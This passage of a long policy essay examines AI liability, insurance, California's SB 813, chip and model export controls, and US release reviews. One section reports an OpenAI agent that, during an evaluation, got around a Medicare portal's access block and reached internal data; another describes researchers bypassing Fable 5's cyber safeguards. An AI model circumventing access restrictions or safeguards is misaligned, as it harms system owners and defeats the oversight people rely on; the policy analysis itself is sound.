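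The comparison with electricity is also weak in one respect, because a power company supplies the same current to a hospital and a forger and cannot tell what either does with it. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests and can watch for suspicious use, at least when customers reach the model through the developer's own servers. A court can therefore reasonably examine whether the developer took the precautions available to it, without holding it responsible for every misuse. Developers of open-weight models have less control after release, and Ball warns that any liability regime could become strict liability for them in practice, because a developer can always guard a closed model more tightly.

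Under the plan, the legislature would take away the claims of people who had no part in a developer's decision to join, and courts would no longer decide whether a certified developer had taken ordinary care to prevent misuse. The commission would not take over that decision. Ball would deny it broad rulemaking power to protect it from political interference, so it could reject a private body but not rewrite its standards. The commission might also hesitate to use its main sanction, revoking a licence, if doing so would expose several large developers to lawsuits at once.

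In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, AI policy researcher Anton Leicht further argues that developers would join only if they feared liability, so the plan works best while tort law remains unpredictable. A legislature that made liability fairer and clearer would weaken their reason to join. Leicht also doubts that money deters developers who believe their next model will transform the world, and notes that a private body has no authority to stop a release. Ordinary tort law has a similar limit, since courts usually act after the harm.

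Ball offers milder versions of the safe harbour. It could apply only to harm below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that threshold, or for all claims, certification could create a rebuttable presumption, meaning a court would assume the developer took reasonable care until the victim produced evidence that it had not. He expects some developers would decline to join on those terms.

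### What became of the shield in California

California came close to testing the idea with SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney. Fathom, a policy organisation where Ball was a fellow and which hoped to become a certifier, supported the bill. The March 2025 draft went further than Ball's proposal. It would have let the state attorney general designate private certifiers and made certification a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional. It would also have protected companies that used a certified system, as well as its developer.

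The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff applied the draft to a hypothetical case in which a company buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The staff warned that companies would have an incentive not to look for dangers, because knowledge of a danger could be evidence of intent. They also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards.

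Opponents included both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies. The attorneys argued that a liability shield was unnecessary, because a developer that followed a good standard could already use it to show reasonable care. They also argued that victims should not lose their claims because a developer followed a poor standard.

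At the hearing on 29 April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, for developers only. California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) records the presumption in the 1 May version. By January 2026, California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer listed the presumption among the bill's provisions and instead described a state commission that would designate independent verification organisations. The trade group TechNet then complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives", which was predictable because the bill no longer offered the presumption as a reward for joining. The June 2026 version added two levels of voluntary standards and provided that failing to meet one would not by itself make a company liable, according to California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813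 (McNerney)* (2026).

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission and gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for verification organisations, which nobody is required to hire. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a developer can submit the audit as evidence and the court decides how much weight to give it.

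This is close to the position the Consumer Attorneys said already existed, and to the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*. The law may still help developers a little, because it removes any argument that such an audit is irrelevant, but it gives them no immunity and creates no presumption in their favour. Connecticut chose something in between in a law enacted in spring 2026. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, its pilot scheme allows up to five verification organisations, whose certification would help a company in court without fully shielding it.

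### Insurance in place of a shield

That essay, which LawAI also published, says SB 813 failed. The bill became law, but without its liability shield. The essay's main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that judge them, which applies to verification schemes with or without a shield. California's law forbids a verification organisation from making its fee depend on the result, but an organisation could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

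LawAI's essay proposes requiring developers by law to buy liability insurance. An insurer is also paid by the company it assesses, but it loses its own money if it underestimates the danger, so it would have a reason to inspect developers' safety measures and charge careless developers more. The proposal depends on keeping liability in place, because if the hospital cannot sue the developer, the insurer will not have to pay for the hospital's loss and has no reason to charge for the risk. LawAI argues separately that liability grows automatically with the danger and leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who often know best which ones are worth their cost.

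Insurers may not be able to judge AI risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that they often cannot see which models their customers use, what they use them for or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurers then cannot tell whether the riskiest companies are the ones buying cover, or whether customers grow careless once they have it. CSIS notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Start-ups are now trying to help insurers price AI risk. A LawAI blog post by someone who works for one of these start-ups leaves open whether insurers will reduce harm or mostly help their customers avoid paying for it.

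Compulsory insurance and private verification could work together. An insurer that cannot inspect a model itself could hire a verification organisation, which would then answer to a company with money at stake. Only a legislature could require every developer to buy insurance.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Tort law loses much of its force when a company can cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, and the developer's assets are worth $200 billion. These numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability. If *p* is the yearly chance of the disaster, *H* the harm and *A* the company's assets, then

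expected harm = *p* × *H* = 1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

expected payment = *p* × min(*H*, *A*) = 1/1,000 × $200 billion = $200 million a year.

The company would pay min(*H*, *A*), the smaller of the two amounts, because it cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a safeguard would remove the danger completely for $500 million a year. It would be worth buying for society, which would avoid $1 billion of expected harm, but not for the developer, which would save only $200 million. If the disaster happened, victims would be left with $800 billion of uncompensated losses even if they won every case.

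The table compares four remedies. It assumes that insurance costs exactly the expected payout and that a pool has five developers of equal size and risk, each liable up to all its assets for a disaster that any of them causes.

| Arrangement | Money available to victims | Expected yearly cost to the developer | What it saves by removing its own risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own assets only | $200 billion | $200 million | $200 million |
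| Assets plus $100 billion of insurance | $300 billion | $300 million | $300 million, if the insurer lowers the premium |
| Pool of five developers | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $200 million; the other four save $800 million between them |
| State pays the remaining $800 billion | $1 trillion | $200 million | $200 million |
| State pays, and charges a fee for the risk | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion, if the fee falls with the risk |

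Even a $100 billion policy would cover only a tenth of the harm, and the developer would still decline the safeguard. The pool would pay victims in full, but it would ruin all five companies. It would not directly give the careless developer a better reason to buy the safeguard, because most of the savings would go to its rivals, but those rivals would have good reason to insist that it did. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes this argument for shared liability among frontier firms, which might monitor one another, share safety technology or set up a joint insurer, as many large American law firms have.

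A state guarantee without a fee would compensate victims but would not change the developer's incentives, and taxpayers would bear an expected cost of $800 million a year. Trout (2024) instead proposes a mandatory government programme that would charge developers of models above a computing threshold a risk-based fee for each training run, and would make developers alone liable for disasters, whether or not they were careless. Trout suggests basing the fee on effective compute, which measures computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The right fee is hard to set. In the example, it should be $800 million if the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, but $8 billion if it is 1 in 100. A fee based on computing power alone would also charge a careful developer as much as a careless one.

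Nuclear power provides the main precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all operators of large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, and Congress has undertaken to consider what to do about any remaining losses, which amounts to a vague promise of public money. Private insurers and operators provide the money below the cap, but Congress created the obligation to pay and set the cap.

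No accident has led to claims near the scheme's limit. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Critics regard the ceiling as a subsidy because it spares operators the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. Japan had no ceiling, and the owner of the Fukushima plant was fully liable for the 2011 accident. Its compulsory cover was ¥120 billion, but compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, and the government had to finance the company so that it could pay. A state may therefore have to fund compensation for a disaster even if it never planned to.

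AI would be harder than nuclear power to insure by pooling losses across the industry. In the United States, a nuclear loss can be spread across more than 90 reactors, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. A reactor accident also has a location and a known range of physical effects, which harm from AI may not.

### How far liability is national

Liability needs a legislature and courts, but they do not have to belong to a single country. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive sets common rules for 27 member states and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof that they were careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim can claim compensation from its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

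The directive also makes it easier to prove the points on which AI claims are most likely to fail. Once a victim has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. Courts consider safety rules when deciding whether a product was defective, but a private certificate doesn't by itself defeat a claim. Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use purely for work. The hospital in the example could not claim under the directive, but a patient injured by a defective AI system could.

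A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who sue over carelessness by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each member state's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

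Treaties can cover more countries than regional law, but they usually leave decisions to national courts. The Paris and Vienna conventions on nuclear damage make the operator of a plant liable regardless of fault, require it to have insurance and generally send claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. The oil spill conventions place similar duties on tanker owners. A separate international fund, financed by companies that receive oil by sea, pays more when the owner's share runs out. Victims can bring their claims in the country where the pollution caused damage, and other member countries must recognise the judgment. International bodies thus already handle much of the compensation for oil spills, which they can do because member states compel oil companies to contribute.

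Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, governments bring claims against other governments. A state that launches an object, or whose territory is used for the launch, must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if a private company owns it. The victim's government presents the claim through diplomatic channels. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and accepted C$3 million three years later. If the two governments cannot agree, a commission can decide the claim, but its decision binds them only if they have agreed to that in advance.

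No treaty of any of these kinds covers AI. Countries that wanted one could copy the oil spill model, with common rules, compulsory insurance and a shared fund, and let their own courts decide claims. Agreeing on what counts as damage would probably be harder than it was for oil, because a spill leaves physical evidence on a coast, while a fraud that uses an AI model might cause losses in a dozen countries and leave its main traces on the developer's servers.

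### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how a cross-border claim would work without such a treaty. On 18 June 2026, during an internal evaluation, an OpenAI agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines. When a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the restriction, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

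ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and told the government on 10 September, by emailing a mailbox for public disclosures. The company said the delay was due to checking the facts. The government had not itself noticed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

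The Australian government is the most likely claimant, since it runs the portal and had to pay for the investigation. Patients would struggle to claim anything, because there is no sign that they lost money or privacy. The government's claim would be modest. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI could argue that the government should bear the cost of replacing a portal that was already out of date.

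The government could sue in Australia, where the portal is and where the loss occurred. Australian courts apply the law of the place where a wrong happened, so Australian tort law would probably govern the case. The government would have to show that OpenAI had carelessly let an agent with internet access run without adequate restraints, or had wrongfully interfered with the government's property. It could also sue in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. A Californian court might still apply Australian law. If it applied Californian law, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from blaming the agent's autonomy.

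Ball's safe harbour would not protect OpenAI in a case like this, even if a private body had certified the company, because OpenAI was running the model itself and so no customer had misused it.

If OpenAI did not have enough assets in Australia to pay the Australian judgment, the government would have to ask an American court to enforce it. No treaty between the two countries requires the court to do so, but under a California statute, the state's courts generally recognise foreign judgments for money. The statute excludes fines and other penalties, so Australia might find it easier to collect compensation from OpenAI than a fine.

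Under Australian criminal law, the main offence of unauthorised access requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. OpenAI said that its models had taken actions the company did not intend. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reported that some experts wanted charges anyway. A government task force examined whether anyone had committed an offence.

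On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident but did not publish the review's findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the recommendations include considering compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* was more definite, saying that Australia would create criminal penalties, though OpenAI was not expected to face any for the June incident.

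Australia has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if an employee or agent bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar offence for AI would not require prosecutors to prove what a company intended its AI agent to do. Developers would probably rely on private standards and audits to show that their procedures were adequate, and an Australian court would decide whether they were.

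## Export controls: licensing chips and models that cross borders

Unlike a liability claim, which begins after someone has suffered a loss, an export control can stop a sale in advance, even when buyer and seller both want it. Companies do much of the daily work, but export controls meet all four tests for government involvement: coercion, territorial jurisdiction, secret information and a choice about public risk.

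### The steps of a licence

Three US departments control exports under separate laws (Cremean, *AI Export Controls*, 2025). The State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury enforces sanctions, and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use items, which are civilian products that also have military uses. Commerce acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to Cremean, the drafters deliberately kept the act broad, and courts tend to uphold agencies' decisions under it.

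Suppose an American chipmaker wants to sell 2,000 AI processors to a data centre in Malaysia. It first looks at the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of restricted product a classification number and a technical threshold. The chipmaker's engineers can measure and classify the processor themselves, but officials have to set the threshold, because it depends on which foreign capabilities the country wants to hold back and how much trade it will give up to do so. A product that is not on the list may still need a licence because of its user or intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose that requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter.

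The chipmaker then applies to BIS and describes the processors, the buyer and the intended use. The State, Defense and Energy departments can review the application too. A company can look up who owns the data centre. Officials may also have intelligence about who is really paying for the chips, and they can consider how the sale would affect an alliance or a trade negotiation.

This kind of information matters in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. In October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset, according to Lau and colleagues. She had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has since testified that he never believed she was a spy. China's foreign ministry called the allegations unfounded, according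 to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

Companies do most of the routine checking of buyers. Under a BIS rule of November 2026, a chip supplier must find out whether a foreign data centre knows who owns its customers, and keep a record of the answer (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

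Companies can also check where the chips are. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing, to install software that can track its processors for US government audits. Location data could reveal that a processor has left Malaysia, but it would not identify the customer renting it. Governments can also do things that software cannot, such as hold a crate at airport customs or, if Malaysia allows it, send BIS officers to inspect the data centre.

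Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. If a chipmaker shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer in its California office, U.S. law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to U.S. citizens or permanent residents. Employers usually comply by screening staff, restricting access to files and logging who opens them.

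BIS can put a foreign company it distrusts on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell that company controlled items. An industry association could circulate its own blacklist, but only companies that chose to follow it would stop selling. Competitors who jointly refuse a customer also risk an antitrust case.

The 2018 act punishes wilful violations with up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil fines can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a violator from exporting. It can impose a civil fine without proving carelessness, so companies have a strong reason to check buyers thoroughly.

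### Selling and renting chips to China

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China still cannot buy. In January 2026 BIS set conditions including a third-party review and limits tied to US sales, and President Trump linked the approval to a 25 per cent fee, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

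By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both buyers as Chinese military companies. A New York Times investigation found that some other approved buyers had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military, Lau and colleagues reported. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped selling H200s to China.

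These approvals therefore do not show whether the sales would have strengthened China's armed forces or, as supporters expected, protected Nvidia's market share against Chinese rivals. But the department approved the sales despite having far more information about the buyers than any private body could obtain, so access to intelligence does not make a government cautious.

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could often rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to customers in China (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim rule to stop this, effective three days later. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

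A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. To calculate this measure, BIS multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 or H200 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly

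12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that TechCrunch reached the same figure. Tencent alone had approval to buy 200 times as many.

If the 2,000 processors in the example are H200s, the chipmaker needs a licence to ship them, because the rule also covers shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. Once the chips are installed, the data centre could rent 700 of them to Chinese customers without reaching the rental threshold. If one Chinese customer later rented 800, the data centre would need BIS's permission, even though the chips had arrived lawfully. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim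 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres already over the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

BIS's requirement applies to the chip and its use. A separate bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate the rental itself. BIS claims that large rentals of this kind have been illegal since October 2023, when it barred exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The National Law Review article objects that the 2023 rule never expressly mentioned computing services. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on such rules, calls the claim contestable. If BIS is right, it could pursue companies for business they had good reason to think was lawful.

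The department has also been slow to enforce its rules. According to New York Times reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then moved to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. On 1 December Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China but maintained that the company had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

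The Commerce Department can currently allow or block chip exports without asking Congress, but that may soon change. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and let Congress review licences, much as it reviews major arms sales. Lau and colleagues had described an earlier draft of the act as a permanent ban. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking machines, including those from allied countries.

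Opponents doubt that the tracking will work and fear that tighter controls will help China's own chipmakers. A former congressman, in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He expects the same to happen with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

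The satellite case is a good reason to take this risk seriously. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence, because Huawei's sales grew while Washington was approving exports of hundreds of thousands of H200s.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the government used export controls for the first time to restrict access to released frontier models. Anthropic had built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to stop people using it for cyberattacks, while only selected organisations could use Mythos 5.

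According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. About a day later, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that Lutnick had backed the order with the threat of prosecution. Only ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary testing framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

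Americans in the United States lost access to the models, although Lutnick's order did not forbid them to use either one. Under the deemed export rule, the order covered foreign nationals inside the country, including those on Anthropic's own staff, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify each user's nationality in real time. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer (2026), and switched off both models for everyone.

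On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests and answers, to block the technique Amazon had found. CAISI tested the new safeguards, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Rasser says the controls lasted 18 days, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* gives 19. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

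#### The administration's case

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The 2018 act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation also lets it demand a licence when a civilian product might help a foreign military's intelligence service. Neither power requires the government to wait until an adversary has used the product.

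The administration could argue that the order worked, since Fable 5 came back with a stronger safeguard that a government laboratory had tested. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the department had assessed "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong users, and found the safeguards for approved partners adequate. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require such a review. Acting without one was faster, which matters because a model that anyone can reach over the internet may do harm long before several departments agree on a response.

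#### The case against it

Anthropic objected that the letter contained no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but it also supported letting the government block unsafe releases, provided the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

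The administration had a good reason not to publish details that might help attackers. That reason does not justify withholding them from the one company that could repair the safeguard, or failing to explain publicly why a complete cut-off was necessary.

The order was also a poor fit for the danger. If the technique helped people break into computer networks, an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one, yet the order did not restrict American users in the United States. The remedy was a better safeguard for all users, and foreigners regained access once the department had accepted it. Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. His wording suggests approval of a product for release, a power that Congress had not explicitly given the department.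 Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

Rasser argues that the government acted on one technology company's unverified claim about another, and he wants a statutory review agency. He would allow emergency orders that courts could review, but the orders would lapse unless an agency produced independently validated written findings in time.

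Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the order. It relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. The government lifted the controls a week later, but in late July Rasser still described the legal question as unsettled.

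In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added an entry for AI model weights, the trained parameters, to the control list. The Trump administration never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and its November rule deleted the entry. Developers therefore have no published threshold for model weights, though they know that the department may send them a letter.

### When a model's answer is the export

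An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog asks whether an AI company exports anything when a person abroad sends its model a prompt and receives a reply. The model's weights stay on the company's servers, which may be in the United States, and only text crosses the border. This makes it harder to apply the government's June order, which required a licence to export the models themselves.

However, a model's output can itself be controlled information. If a user in Iran asks an American model for help with missile guidance and receives a usable design, the design is as dangerous as it would be in an engineer's email. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the law already covers such answers, because it defines controlled technology by its content, not its source. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading US developers with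 plain questions about several kinds of weapon. Each model's answers about at least one kind included information that an expert thought the law would probably control. The test does not establish that the answers were correct, because nobody built anything from them.

An export must have an exporter, who bears the legal responsibility for it. BIS's regulations define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" sending an item. The Iranian user receives the design, so he cannot be its exporter. Just Security concludes the best candidate is the company that runs the model and gives people access to it. Civil liability does not depend on fault, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model.

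A developer would struggle to apply export controls to its model's answers. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be illegal to send to a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about their nationality and location. Published information is generally exempt, but a model may combine published facts into an unpublished design, and an expert might need hours to decide whether the law controls it. Refusing every doubtful request would make the model much less useful to engineers and students. Complying is easier within the developer's own offices, because it knows its employees' nationalities and can log what they ask.

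Developers could build better filters together and a private body could test them, but neither can decide which failures will be legally excused. Just Security recommends that BIS and the State Department issue guidance that concentrates on the most sensitive technologies and takes account of what foreign models can already do. Until they do, each developer has to guess how strict to be, and a cautious company may lose customers to one that takes more risks.

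Open-weight models largely escape this system after their release. Export laws generally exempt public-domain software, and no seller approves each download. When someone in Iran runs a downloaded model on a local computer, the model's output never crosses a border, so no one is exporting anything. A government could try to stop a domestic developer from publishing the weights. After publication, it could still restrict the chips needed to run large models.

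### Common lists and national licences

Governments already share part of this work through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member countries maintain common lists of weapons and dual-use items. They agree on the lists by consensus and apply them through their own laws. Russia's membership makes it hard to add items quickly, and the arrangement doesn't cover every major supplier because China is not a member.

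The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 contains a single control list that binds all 27 member states, but national authorities still decide on individual sales. A French company, for example, applies in France for a licence that is valid throughout the EU. If another member state has refused essentially the same sale within the past three years, France must consult it first, but can still approve the sale.

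| Task | Wassenaar Arrangement | European Union | National governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the control list | Agrees on common lists | Makes one list binding on its members | Put the lists into law; can add items |
| Decide on licences | No role | Sets criteria; issues general licences for low-risk trade | Decide on individual sales |
| Investigate and punish | No role; members share information | Coordinates national authorities | Customs, police and courts |

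States that use the same control lists can still make different licensing decisions. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, finds that they interpret the key terms differently. Under the Wassenaar lists, for example, software may need a licence if it was "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item. A model trained to guide one type of missile fits that description, but a general-purpose model that could help with the same task may not. SIPRI suggests that governments publish their interpretations and add entries to the lists for particularly sensitive AI systems. An international body could draft both.

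Countries can also act outside the common lists. In 2023 the Netherlands began requiring export licences for some of ASML's chipmaking machines, and Japan added 23 types of equipment to its controls. The EU regulation permits such national measures for public security or human rights reasons. A member state could try to use the same power against a frontier model, but it would have difficulty copying the June order because the regulation mainly covers what leaves the EU and has no general deemed export rule for foreigners inside it.

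The United States pressures countries that do not follow its policy. It claims authority over many foreign-made products that rely on American technology, and companies usually comply because they need that technology or the American market. Under the MATCH Act, US officials would first negotiate with allies over chipmaking machines and then impose controls directly on the allies' companies. The Dutch company ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so it would bear much of the cost of a policy its government had not chosen.

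The US has less authority inside foreign data centres. In its November rule, BIS warned countries that tolerating evasion could lead to import restrictions and Entity List designations, but it still depends on local authorities for access and evidence. The same month, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Each host country currently decides what to require, though some proposals for an international treaty on chips would make such disclosures a common obligation.

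## Domestic rules on building and releasing AI systems

Export controls can keep a frontier model from a buyer in Iran, while domestic rules decide whether people at home should have it. These rules govern permission to release a model in the national market and permission to build and run the data centres where developers train models. In the United States, the federal government has begun to control releases without a statute written for the purpose. States, counties and grid operators decide which data centres get built, usually for reasons unrelated to what a model can do.

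### Executive Order 14409 and GPT-5.6

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to design a review of frontier models. The director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, aiming to protect critical infrastructure.

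The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order does not limit how long the public waits after that. A May draft would have given the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order has almost no legal force against a developer. It contains no penalty for refusing access, and it states that its section on frontier models does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also gives developers no rights, so a company that thinks officials have taken too long or chosen the wrong partners cannot use the order to sue. The law firm Ropes & Gray nevertheless called the arrangement voluntary only "in form" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), because it sets up a permanent system for government review before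 release.

The government acted before the procedure was ready. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It would first offer the model to a small group of vetted partners and had given the government their details, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", a remark first reported by The Information and repeated by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*.

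The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office had reportedly raised the national security concerns. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, Kundu (2026) could not find out what a customer had to show to qualify for access. The limits covered all three GPT-5.6 models, including a mid-range one that OpenAI said performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. If that was right, restricting the mid-range model did little to keep new abilities from attackers.

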